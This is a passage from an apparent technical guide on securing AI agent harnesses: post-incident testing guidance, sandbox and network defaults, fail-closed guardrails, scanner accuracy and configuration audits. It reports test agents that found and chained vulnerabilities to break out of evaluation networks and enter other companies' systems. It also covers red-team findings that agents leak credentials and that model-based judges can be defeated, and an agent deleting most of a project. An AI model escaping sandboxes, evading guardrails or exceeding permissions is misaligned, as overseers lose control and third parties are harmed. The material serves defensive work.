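An operator does not need to wait for the result before closing the network, which would have prevented the intrusions under either explanation. A correct setting is still no guarantee. In the Hugging Face incident, the intended boundary allowed the models only to install software packages through an internal proxy, and OpenAI attributed the breakout to vulnerabilities that the models found and combined, not to a wrong setting. (Some press reports, including the one in The Irish Times, also link that incident to Irregular, but OpenAI describes it as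 separate.)

### New guidance for testers

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and that it could resume most of the paused tests. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. AISI is also adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route, which should catch the kind of prompt error that affected some of the July runs.

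Two weeks later, three US agencies (CISA, NIST and the NSA) issued a joint document called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It recommends that testers permit only listed network addresses where possible, send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, and state the scope of the task clearly. It also advises them to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A tester who accepts this cannot dismiss a small gap in the network rules as unlikely to be found.

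The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. An accidentally open test network would probably qualify even if no agent had used it. If Irregular or one of its customers had found the setting in April and reported it as a near-miss, the others could have checked their own tests before anything happened. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the document advises testers to confirm that the network rules, monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents after an incident.

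On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which covers tests in which agents have access to tools, credentials or networks, or run with reduced safeguards. It warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards, and recommends using short-lived credentials and rehearsing the emergency shutdown. The warning about prompts fits the evidence from July, when one prompt gave models false information about the network and another failed to keep agents within scope.

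A developer that pays for outside tests also needs to know which of its runs used a faulty environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the incidents, asks whether a tester that discovers a wrong setting three months later could tell each customer if its tests were affected. The tester can if it stored the effective configuration with every run, including the network rules and the exact prompt. Otherwise it has to rely on transcripts, which may not show that the network was open if the agent never tried to use it.

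The US guidance offers less to the companies whose systems the agents entered. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga points out that the guidance is mainly for organisations that test agents, and that none of the affected organisations was testing one. The guidance does ask testers to coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outside reports. But the two companies that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have reported them.

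## Secure-by-default design

A product is secure by default if it ships with protective settings that apply unless someone deliberately changes them. People still make mistakes with such a product, but as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, they tend to notice a mistake that blocks something. For example, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left a test network open for about three months. If the network had been closed until someone deliberately opened it, the same misunderstanding would probably have caused some failed downloads and a complaint on the first day.

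### Sandbox on, network closed

A harness should enable its sandbox at installation so that operators do not have to find the setting. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents and found that only two sandboxed shell commands by default.

| Agent | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|
| Codex CLI | On, with fallback |
| Cursor | On, with fallback |
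| Claude Code | Off until the user enables it |
| Gemini CLI | Off until the user enables it |
| VS Code Copilot | Off until the user enables it |
| OpenCode | None |

"Fallback" means that if a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to rerun it outside. Some builds and tests need this, but each command the user agrees to rerun then runs without the sandbox's protection.

According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command can write only to the open project and a temporary folder, and it has no network access. When Cursor announced the feature, some models did not support it, so Cursor used its older list of permitted commands for those models. A user who changed models could therefore have lost the sandbox.

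The second rule is to deny network access except to listed addresses. An operator who forgets an address then gets a failed request instead of an open network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs to restrict both files and the network. Without network restrictions, a compromised agent can send out any file it can read, and without file restrictions, it can escape the sandbox and gain network access.

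According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox normally asks the user for approval the first time a command needs to access a new domain. An agent on a server has no user present to give approval, so its harness should refuse connections to unlisted domains and log each refusal.

The invented retailer's email agent would need three entries on its list: the mail server, the customer database and the model provider. The list would stop the agent from contacting an unknown website, but the mail server can deliver a message to anyone. The retailer would therefore also need a rule on recipients, such as letting the agent reply only to the address a customer has on file.

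Operators should also check what the sandbox covers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but its file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the user's machine. Anthropic lists several ways to isolate the whole program instead, so that the same restrictions apply to the file tools, servers and hooks.

### Authentication before a public address

kagent and AutoGen Studio ship without authentication but on a private address, so they become dangerous when somebody changes the network. A program can prevent this by refusing to accept outside connections until authentication is on. Redis, a widely used database, has had such a "protected mode" since 2016. If it has no password and nobody has configured which addresses it should listen on, it answers only programs on the same machine and sends everyone else an error that explains the problem.

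If the retailer's MCP server had worked this way, the employee who published it for a supplier would have received an error instead of exposing the customer database. However, a program cannot always detect that it is public, because a proxy in front of it may accept connections from the internet and pass them on from a private address.

Requiring authentication everywhere avoids the problem, and Mage AI now does this by default. Authentication also protects against people inside the network. In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to test them, describes agents that held one employee's credentials but took instructions from any authorised user of the internal network.

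### Names and unknown settings

A dangerous option's name should make the danger clear. Claude Code's option for skipping approval prompts is called "--dangerously-skip-permissions", which warns the person typing it and lets a reviewer find it with a text search. But Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that users can also enable the same mode with the value "bypassPermissions", which a reviewer who searches only for "dangerously" would miss. OpenAI calls a mode in which guardrails fail open "fail-safe", which is a worse name because it suggests that the mode is safe.

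Unknown settings should cause an error. Otherwise, an operator who misspells a protective setting gets the default without warning. By default, kubectl, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes, rejects configuration files that contain unrecognised fields.

A setting can also have no effect because it is in the wrong place. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions so that the user does not have to. If a developer sets the starting mode to "auto" in a project file, the value has no effect, and Anthropic warns that there may be no error message.

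Rejecting unknown settings causes problems when a company runs several versions of a product, because a new setting that works on updated machines would stop the older ones from starting. This is a nuisance, but otherwise the older machines would run without the new protection. For a setting that only changes the colour of the interface, a warning is enough.

### Permissions that a run can narrow but not widen

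An agent should be able to give up permissions during a run, but only a person should be able to add them. This prevents an agent from removing its own guardrail, as the retailer's agent could do by editing its settings file. Under Landlock, the Linux feature behind the sandboxes in Codex CLI and Cursor, a running process can add restrictions to itself but cannot remove any, so a looser policy requires a new process.

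Claude Code applies a similar rule to some of its settings. Prohibited actions stay blocked in every permission mode, including the one that skips approval prompts. A project file cannot turn on that mode, so the settings in a downloaded project can't switch off the prompts. If a project file specifies that mode, the session starts in Manual mode, where most actions need approval.

If a project file sets auto mode as the starting mode, Claude Code ignores both that setting and the starting mode in the user's own settings, and uses the built-in default. Since version 2.1.283, that default has been auto mode in most interactive sessions. Read literally, these rules mean that a user who has chosen Manual could open such a project and start in auto mode. Users who depend on Manual can check the status bar or select the mode when they start the program. An administrator can disable auto mode for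 the whole organisation.

### A tiered error policy for the email agent

The last rule is that guardrails should fail closed for irreversible actions. The retailer can choose an error policy for each kind of action so that an outage doesn't stop the whole agent. Suppose its agent may also delete customer records on request.

| Action | If the guardrail is unavailable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a message or a database record | Continues | It changes nothing and sends nothing outside |
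| Send a reply | Waits for a person | Nobody can recall an email, but most customers can wait |
| Delete a record | Refused | The loss may be permanent, and deletion is rarely urgent |

Suppose the guardrail fails for an hour, during which 100 emails arrive. On average, each needs two database lookups and one reply, and two customers ask for a deletion. If the guardrail fails closed for every action, the harness blocks the first lookup for each email and the agent gets nothing done. Under the tiered policy, all 200 lookups proceed, the 100 replies wait as finished drafts, and the harness blocks the two deletions.

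If staff take 30 seconds to check a draft and four minutes to write a reply from scratch, the 100 emails take 50 minutes with drafts and 400 without. The retailer could also hold the drafts until the guardrail is working again and can check them, which takes no staff time and delays each reply by an hour at most.

The tiered policy also helps when only some checks fail. In the overload example from the protection formula, failing closed blocked 35% of legitimate actions. With this mix of actions, the tiered policy would hold up about 12% of them if checks time out equally often for each kind. Nearly all of those would be late replies to customers.

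The harness has to assign each action to a tier by fixed rules, because a model that has read a malicious email could describe a deletion as a lookup. A tool that can run any database command doesn't fit in one tier, so the retailer should split it into a reading tool with a read-only database account and a separate tool for deletions. Any unclassified tool belongs in the strictest tier.

Some actions that look like reading also send information. When an agent fetches a web page, the site's owner can see the requested address, which can contain data. During an outage, the harness should therefore treat web requests like replies.

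Letting the agent read without a guardrail still carries some risk, because an injected instruction could make it look up another customer's record and include the details in a draft. The person approving the draft needs to see the recipient and whose record the agent opened, since the text alone may look fine. If nobody responds within, say, a day, the approval request should expire and the email should go to the customer-service team. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, similarly denies access to a file if the user doesn't answer in time.

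Claude Code's auto mode has a similar split. According to Anthropic, Claude Code refuses an action if the server that reviews actions gives no verdict. *Claude Code Auto Mode* explains that read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder skip the review, so a missing verdict should not block them. Edits can destroy work, which is usually tolerable for a developer whose project is under version control, but the retailer should not let edits to its customer database skip review.

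### Evidence from attacks and repairs

NVIDIA's red team tested a range of agents over six months, from simple coding tools to assistants that were always on. The agents it managed to exploit usually had the same four weaknesses:

- no control over who could use the agent;
- tools that could run arbitrary code;
- no restrictions on outgoing network connections;
- passwords or keys that the agent could read as plain text.

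Access control and network restrictions made the testers' work harder. The testers describe agents that ignored unauthorised users as "significantly harder to test". Strict network rules forced them to do everything through the agent itself, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

Even with the network rules in place, the testers could often persuade an agent to reveal credentials in the chat. A sandbox cannot prevent this if the credentials are inside it, so NVIDIA recommends keeping permanent credentials away from the agent. If a task needs a credential, the agent should get one with limited permissions that expires when the task ends.

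NVIDIA also found that prompt instructions and second models that judge the agent's actions could be reliably defeated. It recommends fixed controls outside the model as the first line of defence. This is a reason not to rely on Claude Code's auto mode alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommends using auto mode in an isolated environment.

These findings come from people whose job is to attack agents, which makes them more useful than a vendor's description of its own product. But NVIDIA does not publish the number of agents or the success rate with and without each control, so the findings show that the controls obstruct an attacker, but not by how much. NVIDIA also recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell, as one of the options.

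Shen, Dai and colleagues, in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (2025), examined 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular open-source agent applications. Developers had tried to fix 159 of the vulnerabilities.

| Result of the attempted fix | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No longer exploitable | 104 | 65% |
| Safe only if the user configures it correctly | 12 | 8% |
| Still exploitable | 43 | 27% |

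Shen and colleagues count the first two rows as effective, which gives a success rate of 73%. But the 12 cases in the second row are only partly solved for a defender, because the developers replaced a software bug with a setting, and an operator who gets the setting wrong brings the problem back. Shen and colleagues doubt that users know enough to configure such settings safely, particularly when the safe choice is less convenient.

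Developers most often tried to fix vulnerabilities by filtering out dangerous input, which they did in 93 cases. Of the 43 fixes that failed, 24 involved incomplete filters, and another 17 only added a warning or moved the risky code to a package labelled experimental. A warning in the documentation or an "experimental" label is therefore a poor substitute for changing what the program does.

Developers isolated the risky code in only two cases, far too few to judge how well isolation works. Their comments help explain why they avoid strong restrictions. MetaGPT, an agent that writes software, has to run that software to test it, and sometimes the software is supposed to delete files. One of MetaGPT's developers wrote that "there is always a tradeoff between security and functionality".

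Containers reduce this conflict because the agent can run code without reaching the host machine. But according to Shen and colleagues, a service with millions of users cannot realistically create a new container for each session. Containers are also unsuitable when the agent's job is to change something permanently, such as a database. Someone still has to decide what each container may do, such as whether it may use the internet. The researchers recommend narrower tools, such as one for collecting data and another for drawing charts, so that each tool can have fewer permissions.

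### Sandboxes and approval prompts

Sandboxes can break legitimate work, but they can also save users time. If a sandbox prevents a command from reaching anything important, the harness can run it without a permission prompt. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

Cursor reports a smaller effect. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland (2026) write that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. At the time, about a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox.

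The two figures can't be compared directly, because one counts prompts and the other counts how often the agent stops. Neither company explains how it controlled for differences between users or tasks. For example, developers who work mostly inside one folder may be more likely to keep the sandbox on, and would get fewer prompts from it. Both companies also had an interest in a good result. Still, a drop in interruptions is plausible, and it means a stricter default does not always interrupt people more.

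Cursor's agents initially kept retrying commands that the sandbox had blocked, without asking for more access. The developers changed the tool results to include the restriction that had caused the failure and, in some cases, a suggestion to ask for permission. After that, the agents recovered much better. A vendor that turns on a sandbox without such messages would probably see agents waste more turns and more users disable the sandbox.

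### When strict defaults drive users to switch them off

The main objection to strict defaults is that they interrupt work, so people switch them off and end up less protected than they would be with a milder default. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. They classified the causes, and a report could have more than one.

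| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Failures of the harness | 218 |
| Errors by the model | 168 |
| Problems with the user's review | 105 |

The harness failures include 130 reports in which the policy was too rigid. In 80 reports, the user had approved everything in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

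Zhong and colleagues conclude that "static, upfront policies are not suitable for dynamic, task-dependent agent workloads". An agent that is fixing a build may need a file that nobody could have named in advance. The task fails if the policy forbids that file, but a policy that allows everything means the agent can damage unrelated files.

The 130 reports do not all support the objection. The category also covers policies that were too permissive, such as the ones in Codex, OpenCode and Cursor that let an agent change any file in a project, and the researchers do not say how many reports were of each kind. Public reports also overrepresent dramatic failures, and nobody files one when a strict default prevents a deletion. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, while the rest describe a demonstrated attack or a weakness. The totals therefore show that rigid policies are a common complaint,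 but not whether strict or lenient defaults cause more damage overall.

A secure default can limit an agent's permissions to its task and let the user extend them when needed. YoloFS does this for files. When an agent tries to open a file outside the project, YoloFS pauses the agent and asks the user whether to allow access to that file. The user can save the answer as a rule. The agent can't answer the question or change the rules.

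Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 112 routine file tasks.

| Agent | User interactions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0.4 | 99% |
| Claude Code | 0.9 | 98% |
| Codex | 0.4 | 100% |
| Copilot | 1.3 | 96% |
| Gemini | 2.2 | 75% |

More than halving the interruptions without losing any tasks is a good result. But Codex needed just as few interruptions with an ordinary sandbox and fallback, so an operator doesn't need a new file system to get this benefit. Each task was a single operation, and the test program always allowed access. The experiment therefore measured how often users have to decide, but didn't test whether real users would decide well.

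YoloFS also keeps saved rules for later sessions in the same project, which brings back the problem of exceptions becoming permanent. Rules that expire with the task would avoid this, but users would have to answer a few more questions.

Task-scoped permissions could limit each run of the retailer's agent to the records of the customer who wrote the email. The database would then reject a query for another customer's address, even if an injected instruction led the agent to make it. The harness would have to identify the customer before the model reads the message, and an attacker who can forge the sender's address might still get the impersonated customer's data.

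A second approach is to make actions reversible, so that fewer need approval in advance. YoloFS holds all changes in a separate store until the user accepts them, and after each command it shows the agent what changed. Researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged the project. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it thought the changes were intended, but the user could still reject them. None of the four agents tested without YoloFS reliably prevented the damage.

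The projects in this test had between 10 and 41 lines of code. In a large project, a harmful change would be harder to spot among hundreds of legitimate ones, and users who approve commands without reading them may accept the final changes in the same way. A file system also cannot undo the leak of a password or other secret, and 17% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed involved leaked secrets.

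The retailer could still apply the idea to deletions and emails. It could hide deleted records and erase them after 30 days, which would make it reasonable to let deletions wait for a person during an outage instead of refusing them. It could also hold all outgoing emails for a few minutes so that a guardrail that finishes late can still stop them.

A third answer is to offer a few named profiles, so that a frustrated user can move to a slightly looser one instead of switching everything off. In Claude Code, for example, a user can choose a permission mode that accepts file edits in the working folder but still requires approval for most other commands. Auto mode is looser still, and Anthropic presents it as a middle path between constant prompts and none. If auto mode is unavailable, the session starts in Manual, a stricter profile.

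Profiles make an operator's choice easier to understand, but there is little evidence on whether they stop people from choosing the loosest one. The profile in effect can also change without any edit to the settings file, as happened when Claude Code's built-in starting mode went from Manual to auto. The retailer might define one profile for normal work, one for guardrail outages and a read-only one for maintenance. Prohibitions on actions such as exporting the whole customer database should apply in all three.

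Of these answers, task-scoped permissions probably help the retailer most, because they protect other customers' data even if every approval is careless. Reversible actions are more valuable for coding agents, which work mainly on files. Both still need a strict default, because somebody has to decide what the agent may do before it asks for approval.

### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will legally require many products to have secure defaults. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), but most of its obligations apply later.

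| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' reporting duties |
| 11 December 2027 | The whole Act, including secure defaults |

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline also lists a first set of guidance, published on 27 July 2026. Further technical standards are due on 30 October 2027, which leaves manufacturers only six weeks to apply them before the main deadline.

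Annex I of the EU Cyber Resilience Act, which Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces, requires manufacturers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration", "where applicable" and on the basis of a risk assessment. The manufacturer and a business customer may agree otherwise, but Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Secure by Default* (2026) describes this as a narrow exception for tailor-made products. A vendor could not use it for a standard agent platform by adding a clause to its general terms.

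The Act covers hardware and software, as IBF Solutions notes, but excludes some products that have their own rules, such as medical devices. It also does not apply to free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Many agent frameworks are open source, but a company that sells a product built on one is still responsible for the product's defaults. The retailer would probably have no duties as a manufacturer for an agent it builds only for its own staff and customers' emails, but it could expect secure defaults in the commercial software it buys.

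The Act does not specify which defaults an agent should have. Mondaq's *The Cyber Resilience Act Is Rewriting the Rules of Digital Products Safety* gives unique passwords and a minimal attack surface as examples of secure configuration. On that reading, a commercial product that puts an unauthenticated agent on a public address would be very hard to justify under the Act after December 2027. It is much less clear whether a guardrail that fails open would also breach the secure-by-default requirement, since that would depend on the manufacturer's risk assessment and the coming standards.

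Outside the EU, much of the official advice is voluntary. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries first published joint secure-by-design guidance in 2023. They suggest that vendors replace "hardening guides", which explain to customers how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides". The product then ships with strict settings, and the guide explains the risk of relaxing each one.

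## Auditing an agent's configuration

A secure default protects an agent only until somebody changes it, so operators still have to check which settings are in force and whether they work. They can do this with a five-step configuration audit.

| Step | What it can find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the agents | Forgotten agents and agents without an owner | Agents that appear in none of the sources consulted |
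| 2. Export each effective configuration | The values left after the harness has merged all its sources | Whether the harness acts on those values |
| 3. Compare it with a written baseline | Changed, missing and unexpected settings | Mistakes in the baseline |
| 4. Test that the protections act | Settings without effect, fail-open checks, gaps in the log | Failures under conditions that nobody tested |
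| 5. Repeat after every change | Configuration drift | A change that somebody made and reversed between two audits |

An operator who skips the first step and starts with the tests will test only the agents they remember.

### Listing the agents

The list should give each agent's owner, purpose, harness version, model, tools and credentials. No single source is likely to be complete, so it helps to compare two. For example, if the model provider charges for an API key that no listed agent uses, an agent is probably missing from the list.

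Microsoft Defender provides a ready-made list of agents in a table called AgentsInfo. According to Microsoft, the table covers agents registered with its Agent 365 service, including those built in Copilot Studio, its low-code tool for making agents. The table stores several snapshots of each agent, so a query has to select the latest. Otherwise, the auditor may investigate an error that somebody has already corrected.

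Agents that employees install on their own computers are harder to find. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a detector for them and tests it on difficult cases, such as an agent that runs for only a few seconds or one inside a Linux system on a Windows machine. The tests ran on one author's workstation, so they are limited evidence for a company with thousands of computers. The detector also reports components that are not agents, such as an MCP server running alone. These belong on the audit list too, because an open MCP server can expose data even if no agent uses it.

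### Exporting and comparing the settings

The auditor should export the settings from the running harness, under the agent's own account and in its usual folder, because a settings file is only one of the sources that the harness merges. If the harness has no export command, the auditor has to rely more on live tests. The auditor should remove any passwords and keys from the export before storing it.

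The baseline is a document that records the approved value of each setting, the reason for it and who approved it. It should also give an expiry date for each exception, such as running a guardrail in observe mode for its first week.

A comparison should report values that differ from the baseline, baseline settings missing from the export, and exported settings that the baseline doesn't mention. Upgrades often introduce new settings, and a comparison that checks only the items in the baseline will miss them.

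Some tools can write a baseline automatically. *AgentGate*, a small open-source scanner, records an agent's tools in a lockfile and can stop a software build if the tools later change. A person should review the first lockfile, because any dangerous tool the agent already had becomes part of the approved baseline.

### How a rule examines a setting

A static check reads an agent's settings without running the agent. Each rule selects a group of agents, reads one field for each agent and compares its value with a list of insecure values. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described ten misconfigurations that it repeatedly sees in Copilot Studio agents and provided one or more such rules for each, written as Defender queries.

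The query for broad sharing, from the set called *Copilot Studio AI Agents*, works as follows:

1. It leaves out agents whose records come from the Agent 365 registry.
2. It takes the latest snapshot of each remaining agent.
3. It drops deleted agents.
4. It keeps those whose access policy is "Any" or "Any (multi-tenant)", meaning that the whole organisation, or other organisations too, can use them.
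5. It lists them with their creators and owners.

The query reliably finds those two values, but it would probably miss an agent that its maker has opened to one group of 5,000 people, even though Microsoft's description of the risk includes broad groups. An empty result could mean that no agent has a broad policy, or that the agents that do are in the registry that the query leaves out.

The user authentication field has a similar weakness. According to Microsoft, it can contain "None", "Microsoft" or "Custom", so a rule that searches for "None" passes every custom sign-in, however weak. The rule is still worth running because, according to the description of the no-authentication query in *Copilot Studio AI Agents*, an agent without authentication reaches protected resources as its creator, so an anonymous visitor may get the creator's access.

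The table shows what the queries for all ten misconfigurations flag and what they leave to the auditor.

| Misconfiguration | What the queries flag | What the auditor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Broad sharing | Agents open to the whole organisation or to others | Whether the agent's purpose requires it |
| No authentication | Agents that anyone can use without signing in | Whether the agent is meant for the public |
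| Risky web requests | Unencrypted requests, unusual ports, and services that have a managed connector | Whether the task needs that address |
| Email that could leak data | Recipients chosen by the model, and external mailboxes | Who the agent has to write to |
| Dormant agents and connections | Published agents unused for 30 days, drafts unchanged for 30 days, unused actions | Whether the agent is seasonal |
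| Author authentication | Agents and MCP tools that use their creator's credentials | What the creator can access |
| Hard-coded credentials | Keys and passwords in an agent's topics or actions | Whether the credential still works |
| MCP tools | Agents with an MCP tool | Whether the agent still needs the tool |
| Missing instructions | Published agents that plan their own steps and have no instructions | Whether existing instructions are adequate |
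| No active owner | Agents whose owners' accounts are disabled | Who should take over |

The meaning of a match varies a lot between queries. A match for an agent without authentication usually indicates an error, whereas the MCP query lists tools to review. The query for missing instructions would not flag an agent whose only instruction is to be helpful.

Small decisions can trigger several queries. In Microsoft's example, a support employee connects a help desk agent to a company database through MCP and turns off authentication because only colleagues will use it. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten risks in this agent.

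None of the ten checks covers a guardrail's mode, its error policy, an iteration limit or the content of logs. If the invented retailer had built its email agent in Copilot Studio, the email checks would probably flag it, because the model chooses the recipients and customers have external mailboxes. The agent could pass all the other checks even if its guardrail blocked nothing.

Microsoft recommends asking the agent's owner whether a setting is intentional before changing it. Its checklist then covers narrower sharing, stronger authentication, fixed limits on what the model may decide, and removal of unused parts. For email, it suggests permitting only approved domains or fixed recipients. That would not work for the retailer, whose customers use every common email provider, but the retailer could permit emails only to the address on a customer's file.

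### Built-in audits and open-source scanners

OpenClaw includes an audit command. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the command reads only settings and files by default. The "--deep" option also connects to the live gateway and runs any checks that plugins supply.

Several of the audit's checks find protections that are not in effect. The audit warns about detailed sandbox settings when the sandbox is off. It also warns when an operator has written patterns in the list of forbidden commands, which cannot match anything because OpenClaw compares exact command names. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* also covers the case of an operator who assumes that commands still run in the sandbox although the default has changed.

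Operators can suppress findings they have decided to accept. OpenClaw then removes these findings from the main list but keeps a notice that suppressions are active, and nobody can suppress this notice. This is a good design because readers can tell when someone has filtered a clean report. However, an agent with permission to run shell commands might be able to add a suppression, so the auditor should also compare the suppressions with the baseline.

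The "--fix" option closes open group policies and tightens access to sensitive files, but it doesn't turn on authentication, change network exposure, disable tools or replace passwords. The operator has to make those changes by hand.

| Tool | What it examines | Notable feature, according to its documentation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's audit | One OpenClaw installation | Live checks and a few automatic repairs |
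| *ClawPinch* | One OpenClaw installation | 63 checks in eight categories, with instructions for repair |
| *AgentGate* | MCP tools, skills and software dependencies | Comparison with a lockfile |
| harness-eval | Agent settings, skills and instructions in code projects | The same result every time for the same files |

Before using a scanner, an operator should check whether it sends settings to an outside service. Snyk's *Agent Scan*, for example, uses an API run by Snyk, which blocks accounts that use the standard API for large-scale scanning. The operator should also check whether the scanner starts the MCP servers it examines, since that runs code from the configuration being audited. *AgentGate* starts them only if the user selects an option and confirms.

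### How often scanners are wrong

Neither OpenClaw's documentation nor Microsoft's post gives a false-alarm or miss rate for its checks, but published measurements exist for similar scanners. In the table, recall is the share of real problems that a scanner finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that users add to an agent.

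| Study | What the scanners looked for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) | Security problems in MCP server files | 94–100%, by type of problem | 56% |
| *CatchBench* (2026) | Unneeded capabilities in 1,187 agent configurations | 91% | About 51% |
| *After the Party* (2026) | Risky OpenClaw skills, with three scanners | 22–61% | 51–75% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) | Malicious skills, with Cisco's Skill Scanner | 91% | 69% |

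These figures suggest that an auditor should expect many false alarms. The 51% for *CatchBench* is calculated from its published recall and combined score. On the same measure, a scanner that flagged every capability would be right about 43% of the time, so the real scanner did only slightly better than flagging everything. Language models supplied the labels for that test, which makes the exact numbers less certain.

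A rule's accuracy depends heavily on what it checks. In *Same Name, Different Server*, precision was 79–93% for rules that matched a narrow pattern, such as a package without a fixed version, and 17–24% for rules that depended on how a program later used a value. Most checks of a single setting resemble the narrow-pattern rules and are probably fairly precise, but nobody seems to have measured this for the built-in audits.

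The high recall in that study may also not hold for other files, because the researchers measured it only on the files they labelled. They inspected 120 files without any alert and found a real problem in two, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.9%.

The same vendor's scanner can perform very differently in different tests. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Cisco's scanner found 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 55% of the harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a local configuration of the scanner found 2.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. The test sets and scanner settings both differed, so neither result shows what an operator would get.

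A false-alarm rate of 55% is much worse in use than in a test where more than half the skills are malicious. If 10 of 1,000 skills were malicious, the scanner would find about nine of them but also flag about 545 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct.

Running several scanners is of limited help. The three scanners in *After the Party* gave conflicting results for 23,702 of 61,990 skills (38%). Of the skills that none of them flagged, 24% were risky by the study's reference standard, after weighting the sample.

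*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues at Red Hat, 2026) shows how a scanner can misread a setting even when its results seem well checked. The researchers ran harness-eval on 2,660 public agent setups and found that 409 (15.4%) had an MCP package without a fixed version or a permission that lets the agent run a broad class of commands without asking. These settings may be deliberate, so the setups are worth reviewing but are not proven errors.

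The same team separately wrote a second program, which reproduced nearly all the findings. But both programs treated a broad permission for "find", a file-search command, as permission to run any program, because "find" can start other programs. Claude Code excludes that use from the permission. The researchers noticed this only when they read Claude Code's documentation, and then withdrew 62 findings.

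Kapner and colleagues distinguish evidence that a setting exists, evidence that the product's documentation gives it a certain meaning, and evidence that a deployment behaves that way. Their study provides the first two kinds, but they did not measure recall or the effect on running agents.

### Canary tests

For the retailer, a canary test could be a harmless but forbidden email to one of the company's own mailboxes. If the guardrail works, the harness refuses the email and logs the refusal. If it doesn't, the email arrives in that mailbox instead of a customer's.

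A test that simply asks the agent to send the email can give a false pass because the model may decline on its own. A better test replaces the model with a script that always requests the forbidden tool call, as Dantuluri and Sundi did with LangGraph. A further test with the real model can show how the whole agent behaves.

A canary can also be stopped by something other than the guardrail. If the mail server is down, for example, no email arrives even if the guardrail allows it. Each canary therefore needs a permitted counterpart that must succeed, such as an email to a test customer's address. The auditor should also confirm that the log records the guardrail as the reason for the refusal.

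One refusal does not vouch for the other protections, because a control can judge only actions that reach it, as Toyoda and colleagues point out. The auditor needs a separate canary for each:

- for the sandbox, reading a marker file outside the permitted folders;
- for the network rules, contacting an address that the company owns but has not listed;
- for the settings file, making a harmless edit from the agent's account.

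A fixed rule should give the same result every time, so one canary is enough to show that it is connected. A guardrail that uses a model needs more examples. Even if it refuses 30 out of 30, its true miss rate on similar examples could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

### Making the guardrail fail

To test the error policy, the auditor makes the guardrail unavailable and watches what the harness does. The auditor should run this test on a copy of the agent that has the same effective configuration but no real customers, because a guardrail that fails open would leave real actions unchecked.

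Besides stopping the service, the auditor should delay the service's response beyond the timeout, return an unreadable response and use an expired key, since a program may handle each fault differently. For each fault, the auditor requests one action from each tier of the error policy (for the retailer, a lookup, a reply and a deletion) and checks that the harness follows the policy.

The log should mark each of these checks as "not completed", and somebody should receive an alert. After restoring the service, the auditor repeats the canary test to confirm that the guardrail is blocking again.

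### Forcing a run to its limit

Testing the iteration limit requires a task that can never finish. The auditor can give the agent a test tool that always returns "not ready, try again", and script the model to keep calling it. The auditor should also set a separate spending cap in case the limit doesn't work. Scanners such as IAL-Scan can find loops in the code that have no limit, but this test shows when an existing limit stops a run.

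Besides recording the turn on which the run stops, the auditor should check whether sub-agents started with fresh turn allowances, whether the harness marked the result as cut short, and whether a scheduler restarted the run.

### Matching the log with an independent record

To find missing log entries, an auditor has to compare the log with separate records, such as those kept by the email agent's mail server and database. Suppose the harness logged 412 replies yesterday and the mail server sent 415 messages from the agent's account. Three messages either bypassed the harness or never reached the log. If the harness has entries that the mail server lacks, those messages may have failed on the way. Errors of both kinds can cancel out in the totals, so it is better to match individual messages by their identifiers.

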